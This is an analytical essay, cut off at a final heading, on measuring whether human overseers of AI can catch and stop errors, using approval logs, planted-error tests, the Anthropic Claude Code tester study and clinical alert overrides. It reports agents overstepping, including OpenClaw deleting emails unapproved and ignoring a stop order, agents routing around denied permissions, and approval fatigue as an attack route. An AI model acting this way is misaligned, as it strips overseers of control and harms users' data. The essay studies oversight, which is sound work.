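# Judging whether human overseers of AI can intervene: observable indicators and tested capacity

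## What an overseer must be able to do

Human oversight of AI means making a person responsible for checking an AI system while it works and giving them the power to correct or stop it. Radiologists oversee diagnostic software, robotaxi companies' staff oversee their cars, and programmers oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into two jobs, monitoring what the system does and intervening when necessary. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and many organisations rely on it even where the law doesn't require it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

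Organisations usually record who was on duty for this checking, what they approved and how long they took. These records are good evidence that a person was there, but much weaker evidence that the person could have caught a mistake.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A driverless Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The car's software then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving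 System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which names no probable cause.

This case is a slightly unusual example of oversight because the car had done the right thing before it sent its question, and a person's answer undid that. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the agents as advisers whose suggestions the software can reject, but nothing stopped this wrong answer to a safety question from taking effect. Seven robotaxi and self-driving truck companies had assured a US senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt that. Waymo also could not assume that the car would handle school buses correctly by itself. The company had already recalled 3,067 vehicles over the problem in December 2025, and in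 November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a query into whether the software fix had worked, since most of the incidents came after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Waymo reports that its agents hold driver's licences, pass background checks and drug tests, and are tested for colour blindness and spatial recognition. It also reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and that the median one-way delay on the connection to US centres is about 150 milliseconds. These are sensible things to check, since a colour-blind agent, for example, might well misjudge red lights. But none of them measures how often an agent who is shown a school bus with its signals on reports that the signals are on.

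### Present, attentive, authorised, able

An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor an AI system and to correct or stop it when it errs. An indicator is anything observable that people take as a sign that the overseer can do this, such as an approval, a glance at the screen or a four-minute review. People use indicators to judge the overseer's capacity to intervene, which is the probability that, under normal working conditions, the overseer notices a given kind of error, understands it and corrects it before it causes harm.

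An overseer can be present, attentive and have authority, and still be unable to do the job. Most attendance records show only that the person was there. Attention is more useful, but a person can watch a screen closely without knowing what a wrong output would look like. Authority depends on permissions and job descriptions.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was in roughly that position in February 2026. She had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without approval. She noticed, understood what was happening, and had the authority to stop it, but it kept going when she told it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts from her posts that she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

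The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his database in a different way. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to update a website when he realised it was destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. Fortune (2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes the outage as a series of small decisions, each reasonable at the time. He approved the "destroy" command himself and had the authority to do so, but he did not know what he was approving.

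### The chain from noticing to averting harm

These cases broke at different points, which suggests writing capacity as a product:

P(harm averted) = P(noticed) × P(understood, given noticed) × P(corrective action in time, given understood) × P(action works)

The last factor is conditional too: it is the chance that the action works, given that the overseer took it in time.

If each of the four links succeeds with probability 0.8, the overseer averts the harm about two times in five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). An organisation that tested only one link would probably be satisfied with a score of 0.8. Perfecting a single link would raise the overall probability only to 0.51. To avert nine harms in ten, with all links equal, each would have to reach about 0.97.

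An overseer can notice an error only if it reaches them, and an automated monitor may never pass it on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines how far the leading AI developers have automated review, puts the share of AI agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%. Grigorev's approval was a failure of understanding. Acting in time depends on the time budget, the interval between the first usable sign of an error and the point when it is too late to correct it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes timing this interval in three parts, from the agent's action to the automated flag, from the flag to the human review, and from the review to the fix. Yue's phone is an example of the last step failing. The published record doesn't show which step failed in Austin. The agent there may have missed the lights, seen them and misread the scene,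 or given the wrong reply. Markey's office raises the possibility that the agent saw a delayed picture, in which case the fault would lie in the information the agent was given.

The formula uses the probability that overseers understand an error given that they noticed it, which can differ from the probability that they understand an error someone shows them. Suppose half the overseers are specialists, who notice 90% of errors and understand 90% of the errors they see, and half are novices, who manage 30% on both. The whole group averages 60% when tested on noticing errors, and 60% when shown the errors and tested on understanding them. Multiplying these averages gives 36%. But the true rate of both noticing and understanding an error is 45%, the average of 81% for specialists and 9% for novices, because the specialists notice more errors and are also more likely to understand them. The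 conditional probability to use in the formula is therefore 75%, which is 45% divided by 60%.

Ignoring the conditions can also make overseers seem more capable than they are. A takeover drill that opens with an alarm gives everyone all the available time to act. An overseer who has to find the error unaided uses part of that time to find it, so the drill overstates how often people act in time.

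Errors also differ in how hard they are to notice, understand and fix, and an error that is easy in one respect may be hard in another. A wrong figure deep in a table is hard to notice, but easy to understand and fix once someone sees it. A "destroy" command is easy to see on the screen, but it may be unclear what it will destroy, and the overseer may have only seconds to find out. An overseer's capacity is therefore always specific to a kind of error and a set of conditions.

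The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* is a method for estimating the probability of operator error. It models a human action as detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams. The overall probability of failure is P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), where Pc is the probability that the person fails at one of those functions even with plenty of time, and Pt is the probability that the person needs more time than is available. If Pc is 0.1 and Pt is 0.2, the person fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

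The NRC computes Pt from the full distributions of the time needed and the time available, an approach worth copying. An overseer who needs 20 seconds on average and has 30 on average will still fail when a slow response coincides with a fast error. The NRC's attention to coordination between teams is also worth copying in any organisation where the person who spots the problem has to telephone someone else to stop the system. Its error probabilities are less suitable to copy because it compiled them for nuclear plants.

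### Counting catches and false alarms

Take an overseer who reviews 1,000 outputs from an AI system, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Output is wrong (20) | Output is correct (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer rejects it | 16 caught | 49 false alarms |
| Overseer approves it | 4 missed | 931 rightly approved |

The catch rate is the share of errors that the overseer detects and stops, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that contain errors, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

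The share of errors an overseer catches and the share of good work they reject don't mean much separately. For example, someone who rejects everything catches every error. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. Someone who demands less evidence will catch more errors and reject more good work.

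When AI errors are rare, accuracy is a misleading measure of an overseer. This overseer judged 947 of 1,000 outputs correctly, but a colleague who approved everything without looking would have been right on 980. Scoring overseers by accuracy, or by agreement with the AI, therefore favors those who do nothing, and more so as the AI improves. This overseer caught 16 errors and raised 49 false alarms, so the oversight is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

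If the AI improves until only 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and the overseer's two rates don't change, rejections stay at around 50, but only about 3% of them are justified, compared with 25% before. After months of being wrong about 97 times in every 100 when they reject an output, people would probably learn to stop rejecting.

Never overriding a machine is strong evidence that an operator is not reviewing only if the operator has seen enough outputs to expect errors. At one error per 1,000 outputs, a person who has reviewed 50 of them has a 95% chance of having seen no errors. Over 1,000 outputs at the 2% base rate, however, never overriding is strong evidence that the operator is not reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and defend software, therefore goes too far for small samples when it states that an operator who never overrides a machine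 with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing.

In ordinary work, nobody logs the errors that nobody notices, so an overseer's catch rate can't be calculated. Testers can measure it by planting a known number of errors in the overseer's work and counting how many are caught. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a company-wide version, which places deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the AI agents' activity and counts the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the people. This measures the monitors and people together, so a test of the overseer alone has to ensure that the flaws reach the overseer. A test that ends when the overseer clicks "reject" also doesn't show whether the rejection would have stopped anything.

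Planting errors can also reveal which types a reviewer tends to miss. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and counted how many each of several AI reviewing programs found. One program, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, found 41% overall. It found about half of the numerical, mathematical and general errors but only 9% of the faulty citations, so the overall figure doesn't reflect its performance on any of these types. Nearly all the programs also found a larger share of the errors as they became more blatant. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for people, but an organisation that plants only blatant numerical errors can expect its test to overstate human reviewers' ability as well.

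### Accurate records, wrong conclusions

The overseer in the table rejected 65 of 1,000 outputs. A second overseer who rejects 65 of 1,000 at random catches, on average, 1.3 of the 20 errors. Both have the same override rate in the log, so even though the log is accurate and complete, that rate can't be used to distinguish a good overseer from a useless one. People who design tests would call the record reliable but not valid, because it consistently and accurately measures something other than the ability in question.

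The problem predates AI by decades. Industrial plants used to make operators write down instrument readings at intervals to force them to pay attention. But an operator could keep a perfect log without paying attention because, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

Approval buttons have the same weakness and a second one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an approval step may only record a click before an action that the click could not alter. It recommends tracing a proposed action from approval to its lasting effect, to check whether the reviewer gets the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every path, and whether changing the action after approval triggers a new request. The author's own approval queue failed this audit when the author ran it,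 although the queue was built specifically to keep certain decisions in human hands.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. It recommends testing reviewing power directly. This seems right, and such tests can also show which indicators are useful, which matters because indicators are cheap to collect and organisations will go on collecting them regardless. Organisations can plant errors for a while and check whether the share that reviewers catch rises and falls with the indicator. Review time, for example, is worth tracking only if longer reviews go with more catches, however precisely the software records it.

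### What theorists say effectiveness requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known set of conditions. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identifies four things a person needs in order to do that.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or actions that the workplace ignores by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would cause. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow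 through, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. An overseer lacks self-control in this sense if the task, such as watching a fleet of self-driving cars, is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

Most of these conditions correspond to links in the chain. Epistemic access covers noticing and understanding, self-control affects noticing and acting, and causal power determines whether the action works. Fitting intentions have no link of their own, but if an overseer sees the problem and would rather not make trouble, test results will show a failure to act in time. More training won't fix that kind of failure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designing the job to be stimulating and meaningful might help.

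Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. It follows that a well-meaning overseer who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to be effective is not morally responsible for the harm, and an organisation cannot change that by naming the person as the overseer.

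The conditions are hard for an auditor to apply because they require "sufficient" power and knowledge without specifying how much is sufficient. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also notes that the framework includes no empirical validation of a universal test. One definition, based on the chain, is that power and knowledge are sufficient for a given error when the probability of averting the harm is high enough for what is at stake.

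Gaube and colleagues build on the same four conditions, with questions closer to what an auditor can check. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, and whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer is capable of acting, which includes authority, skill, willingness and situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). They also ask whether the intervention is feasible, given its cost, effort and urgency. Separating availability from detection is the most useful step, because both failures look from outside like an overseer who missed something. If a warning never appeared on the screen, retraining the overseer won't fix the problem, and the screen has to be changed.

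They also distinguish three demands an organisation may make of an overseer. The easiest is to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. A harder one is to find errors in output that looks normal. The hardest is to work with the AI so that the two do better together than either would alone, which requires leaving correct outputs unchanged as well as catching wrong ones.

Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Writing down the roles takes little effort, and in the hiring case it exposed a risk that each of two overseers would leave the job to the other. But a completed template only describes how oversight is arranged. It doesn't show what share of errors the overseers catch, and in their own definition, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely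 and less severe.

### Bainbridge's ironies

All of these conditions can hold when an organisation checks them and fail a year later, even if nobody changes anything. Bainbridge explained why in 1983, writing about process plants and aircraft.

Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, typically monitoring the process and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use. Experienced operators adjust a process smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough only watching may have become an inexperienced one. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy last correction. These problems arise in an emergency, when the job demands more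 skill than usual.

Knowledge suffers too, because people recall information more easily when they use it often. Operators' awareness of what is currently happening also suffers. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has just been called in by an alarm hasn't had that time.

Monitoring is also hard, even though it takes no manual skill. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Automatic alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. If the computer is there because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

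Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Better automation can still reduce the number of missed errors even as the overseer's skills decline. Suppose a system's errors fall from 100 in 10,000 outputs to 10, while the overseer's catch rate drops through disuse from 80% to 40%. Missed errors still fall from 20 to 6. But each remaining error is less likely to be caught, which matters greatly if one of them is catastrophic. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Programmers who review an agent's code after years of writing their own are in a similar position, but her evidence came from industrial operators and doesn't establish how quickly a code reviewer's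 judgment fades.

She recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impossible. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She opposed the popular idea of making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends something that sounds very similar, which is exposing reviewers to planted faults so that they keep checking. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because overseers have no reason to hold planted errors against the AI system if the organisers reveal each one afterwards.

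## What approval, override and review-time records show

Auditors checking whether an overseer can intervene usually start with the logs of approvals, overrides and review times, because these logs already exist.

Suppose an AI agent asks for permission 1,000 times, 10 of the requests are dangerous, and the overseer approves 970. The 30 rejections may include all 10 dangerous requests or none of them. The catch rate could be 100%, 0% or anything in between, and the approval rate would be 97% in every case. The rejection rate mixes two different things:

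rejection rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

The log gives only the left-hand side of the equation. In this example, an overseer who catches every error has a false alarm rate of 2% (20 of 990), and one who catches none has a rate of 3% (30 of 990). A difference of one percentage point in false alarms is therefore enough to make the two overseers look the same in the log.

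An approval rate puts an upper limit on how many errors an overseer can have caught. If 60 of the 1,000 requests were dangerous, an overseer who rejected 30 caught at most half of them. An auditor who knows roughly how common dangerous requests are can therefore sometimes fail an overseer on the approval rate alone, but needs other evidence to pass one.

The number of overrides doesn't show whether an official catches the software's mistakes. If software recommends the wrong decision in 100 of 1,000 cases and an official overrides it in 200, those 200 may include all of the wrong recommendations or none. Even when the official overrides a wrong recommendation, the replacement decision may also be wrong.

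Comparing approval rates can be misleading when overseers review different sets of requests. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's task required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond it, such as reading the user's recent bank transactions. One group had to approve or deny all 18. For another group, an AI model allowed 8 routine actions and asked about the remaining 10, which included all 7 that went beyond the task. Yan's averages imply that the first group approved about 73% of the requests it saw and the second about 59%. This difference comes mostly from which requests reached each group. Despite its lower approval rate, the second group blocked 54% of the actions that went beyond the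 task, against 60% in the first group, a gap that may well be due to chance.

### Claude Code's permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) is unusual in giving both an approval rate and a catch rate for the same kind of decision. In manual mode, Claude Code, the agent Grigorev was using, asks the user before it runs a command. The article announces that an automated check will make most of these decisions by default, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly.

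Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the 97% rate suggests that many users click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 1% of prompts were dangerous, a careful reviewer who rejected all of those and about 2% of the safe ones would also approve about 97%.

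By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so Claude Code's users don't agree to everything. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, and a plan for a whole task contains much more to disagree with than a single command does. The gap between 39% and 3% reflects different material and perhaps also different levels of attention.

The 97% approval rate also excludes any action, however dangerous, that users have let the agent take without asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts.

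To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring.

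People caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Together, the testers and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is only slightly better than the check alone. The 5% is a rough figure because Anthropic doesn't give the number of different commands in the study. If many testers saw the same ones, the 116 misses may come from just a few commands.

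At least some of the testers were paying attention to the prompts. Users in ordinary work reject 3% of prompts, and if the testers rejected harmless prompts at the same rate, they were four or five times as likely to reject the dangerous one. Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for either the testers or the check in this study. In Anthropic's earlier tests, an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

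It is unclear how far the 13.6% figure applies to other overseers. The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so a bad approval did them no harm. People guarding their own code might take more care. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, and the planted commands were blatant. These effects would change the figure in opposite directions, and the study doesn't show which is larger.

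Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result would be the same whether everyone caught about one dangerous command in seven or one person in seven caught nearly all of them and the rest caught none. The difference matters to an organisation choosing overseers, because in the second case it could solve much of the problem by finding the people who catch them.

### Real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

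Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers real harm in projects that users had reason to care about. But users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. If people already tended to do that, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual approval worked well.

The percentages also depend on what the monitoring flags. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automated ones. The published percentages would then mean about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful automated ones, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller than the published one.

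Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. About half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. The automated mode suspends the broadest rules, but they stay in force in manual mode. Harm of this kind would be a good reason to change the settings, but it is weak evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see.

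### Approval fatigue and other reasons for saying yes

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. The tester study offers some direct evidence for it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

That decline would barely show in an approval log. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% means reviewers catch less than a third as many dangerous prompts, but it raises the approval rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

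Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the command appeared. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the decline, but some of it may be because the testers who got through more than 50 prompts were quicker and less careful from the start.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers causing it deliberately. If the decline in the tester study is real, an attacker might only need to send fifty harmless requests before the harmful one.

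*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that habit or pressure to deliver may explain a long run of approvals as well as fatigue does, and cautions against treating such a run as a sign of growing trust. The approval prompt can also be at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counted 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. These prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Rest would help a tired overseer, but not one who can't tell from the prompt what the command does.

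Rejections are just as ambiguous. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another route after a user denies permission, so the number of rejections can overstate how many harmful actions a person stopped.

People can also supervise an agent without approving anything. Anthropic's study of Claude Code use found that new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that this share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. Someone who lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong could be a better overseer than someone who approves every step, but would appear inactive in a log of approvals.

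### When dismissing the machine is right

In hospitals, an override usually means that a clinician has dismissed a software warning, such as when a doctor prescribes a drug despite an alert that the patient may be allergic to it. Here the software is checking the person, but the log has the same gap, because it doesn't record which dismissals were right.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 drug allergy alerts from one year at a large hospital in Alabama. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Many of these overrides were probably right, since in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list.

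Even so, it isn't clear that the clinicians were reading the alerts. They overrode 98.9% of them when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. If they were relying on the patient's history, the second figure should be noticeably lower. Severity made little difference either, with override rates of 98.5% for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for the rest. Masud and colleagues accept that the clinicians may have been clicking automatically. The reasons clinicians select when they override an alert don't establish whether they read it, because some physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

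Override records were much more informative for a different alert, which warns prescribers when a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that prescribers overrode 37% of these alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had an earlier prescription for such a painkiller on record, and the published totals imply only about 4% when there was none. A rate that changes this much with a relevant fact is better evidence that prescribers are thinking about the patient than any overall rate could be. It doesn't prove that the overrides were right, since a patient who has taken a drug before may still be at risk from it.

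Judging whether dismissals are right requires checking the alerts themselves. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pairs of pharmacists at a German hospital reviewed 647 medication alerts, most of which the software had classed as severe. Only 105 were both correct and relevant to the patient, so a doctor would have been right to dismiss about five in six. The pharmacists also made 158 interventions that no alert had prompted, compared with 86 that followed an alert, and a log of responses to alerts would not include the problems that never raised one.

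Overall override rates can also combine alerts that have little in common. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's review system stopped 96.9% of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. Pooling the counts gives 33%, which isn't close to the rate for any of the three types.

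In one study of AI-assisted diagnosis, people accepted most of the AI's advice and should have accepted more. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI system's answers. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 96% of them. They rejected its answer in the other 104 and were right in only 32%.

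The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images. Clinicians using it were right in 90% of readings, so they would have done better by copying its answers. When the AI was wrong, they still gave the right answer a little over half the time, but they also departed from about 8% of its correct answers. Because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, these departures lost around 100 correct diagnoses and gained fewer than 40. The AI might do less well in ordinary practice, since the study left out images on which two experts disagreed. An auditor who saw an acceptance rate of 79% and asked these clinicians to be more sceptical would probably have made them less accurate.

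Studies of public officials also find that overrides often make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined judges who set bail using an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An auditor couldn't tell from the number of overrides which group a judge belongs to.

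*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied Sweden's public employment service, where an algorithm recommends which jobseekers should get extra support. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm at directing support to the people least likely to find work without it. The caseworkers may have had other aims, though. When they turned down a recommendation because they expected the person to find work anyway, their predictions were better than chance. In child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that staff who used an algorithm with discretion produced smaller disparities by race, gender and income than the algorithm would have alone. An organisation has to decide what a decision is supposed to achieve before an auditor counts an override as a mistake.

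Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool that reviews clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study that OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, describes how Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda recognised that a high share could mean that clinicians hadn't seen the alerts, hadn't read them or had decided not to act on them.

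It therefore also ran the tool for a comparison group of clinicians who never saw the alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended in red, which suggested that seeing the alerts made little difference. After Penda made the tool faster and more reliable and coached its clinicians, the rate fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts but stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

Independent physicians then rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, and in 21% of those that ended with a green one. The error rate for the choice of tests was about 30% regardless of the final colour of the alert about tests. So Penda has good reason to monitor the diagnosis alerts that clinicians leave unresolved, but unresolved alerts about tests are a weak indicator of the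 quality of care.

### What review time can rule out

A very short review time can show that the reviewer didn't read the material during the review. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word summary takes two minutes to read, so someone who approves it five seconds after opening it hasn't read it in that time. They may have read it elsewhere beforehand, which an auditor can ask about.

The minimum review time depends heavily on the task. The ear specialists and trainees took a median of 3 seconds per image both with and without the AI's answers, but their accuracy was 64% without them and 90% with them. Most of these readings, including most of the correct ones, would have failed a rule that every review last at least ten seconds.

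A long review time is weak evidence that the overseer studied the case, since they may have been answering the telephone or out of the room. Harder cases also tend to take longer, so a slow overseer may have been given harder work. In Yan's experiment, people who saw all 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each. People who saw only the 10 that the model passed on spent about 12 seconds on each but were no better at blocking. A larger share of the actions they saw needed thought, so any comparison of review times should use the same kinds of case.

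The average review time can hide very short reviews, which matter most. Nine approvals of 2 seconds each and one of 582 seconds average one minute. If an auditor knows roughly how long a case takes to read, the number of reviews shorter than that is much more useful.

Total workload can be more informative than individual review times, which are easier to inflate by leaving a window open. An overseer who handles 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each on average. If a proper review takes at least two minutes, they can properly review no more than 240 of them. Unless they can tell in advance which cases need attention, they will properly review at most about a quarter of the cases that contain errors. The same limit applies to programmers who review an agent's code, although it is much harder to determine how long a proper code review takes.

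## What activity and confidence show when people review an AI agent's work

When someone reviews an AI agent's work, software can log not just the final approval but also which tests the reviewer ran, what they asked the agent and how much they typed. It can also ask them afterwards how confident they feel. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared signs like these with whether people caught the agent's errors.

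Thirty-six people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, worked with a coding agent on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and visibly failing code for the third. Participants had to get each solution through automatic checks before submitting it. These checks caught the visible failures, which a comment also pointed out, but missed the silent defects. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and software logged their typing, cursor movements and messages.

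The study separates three things that people tend to call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had checked, measured by their own ratings of thoroughness and confidence from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect. The first two are indicators, and the third is a catch rate that counts a defect only if the participant also fixed it.

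Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). That figure depends heavily on which defects were used, since participants fixed the easiest in 9 of 12 cases and the hardest in 1 of 12. The paper reports no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how often they changed code that was already correct.

### Where the reviews failed

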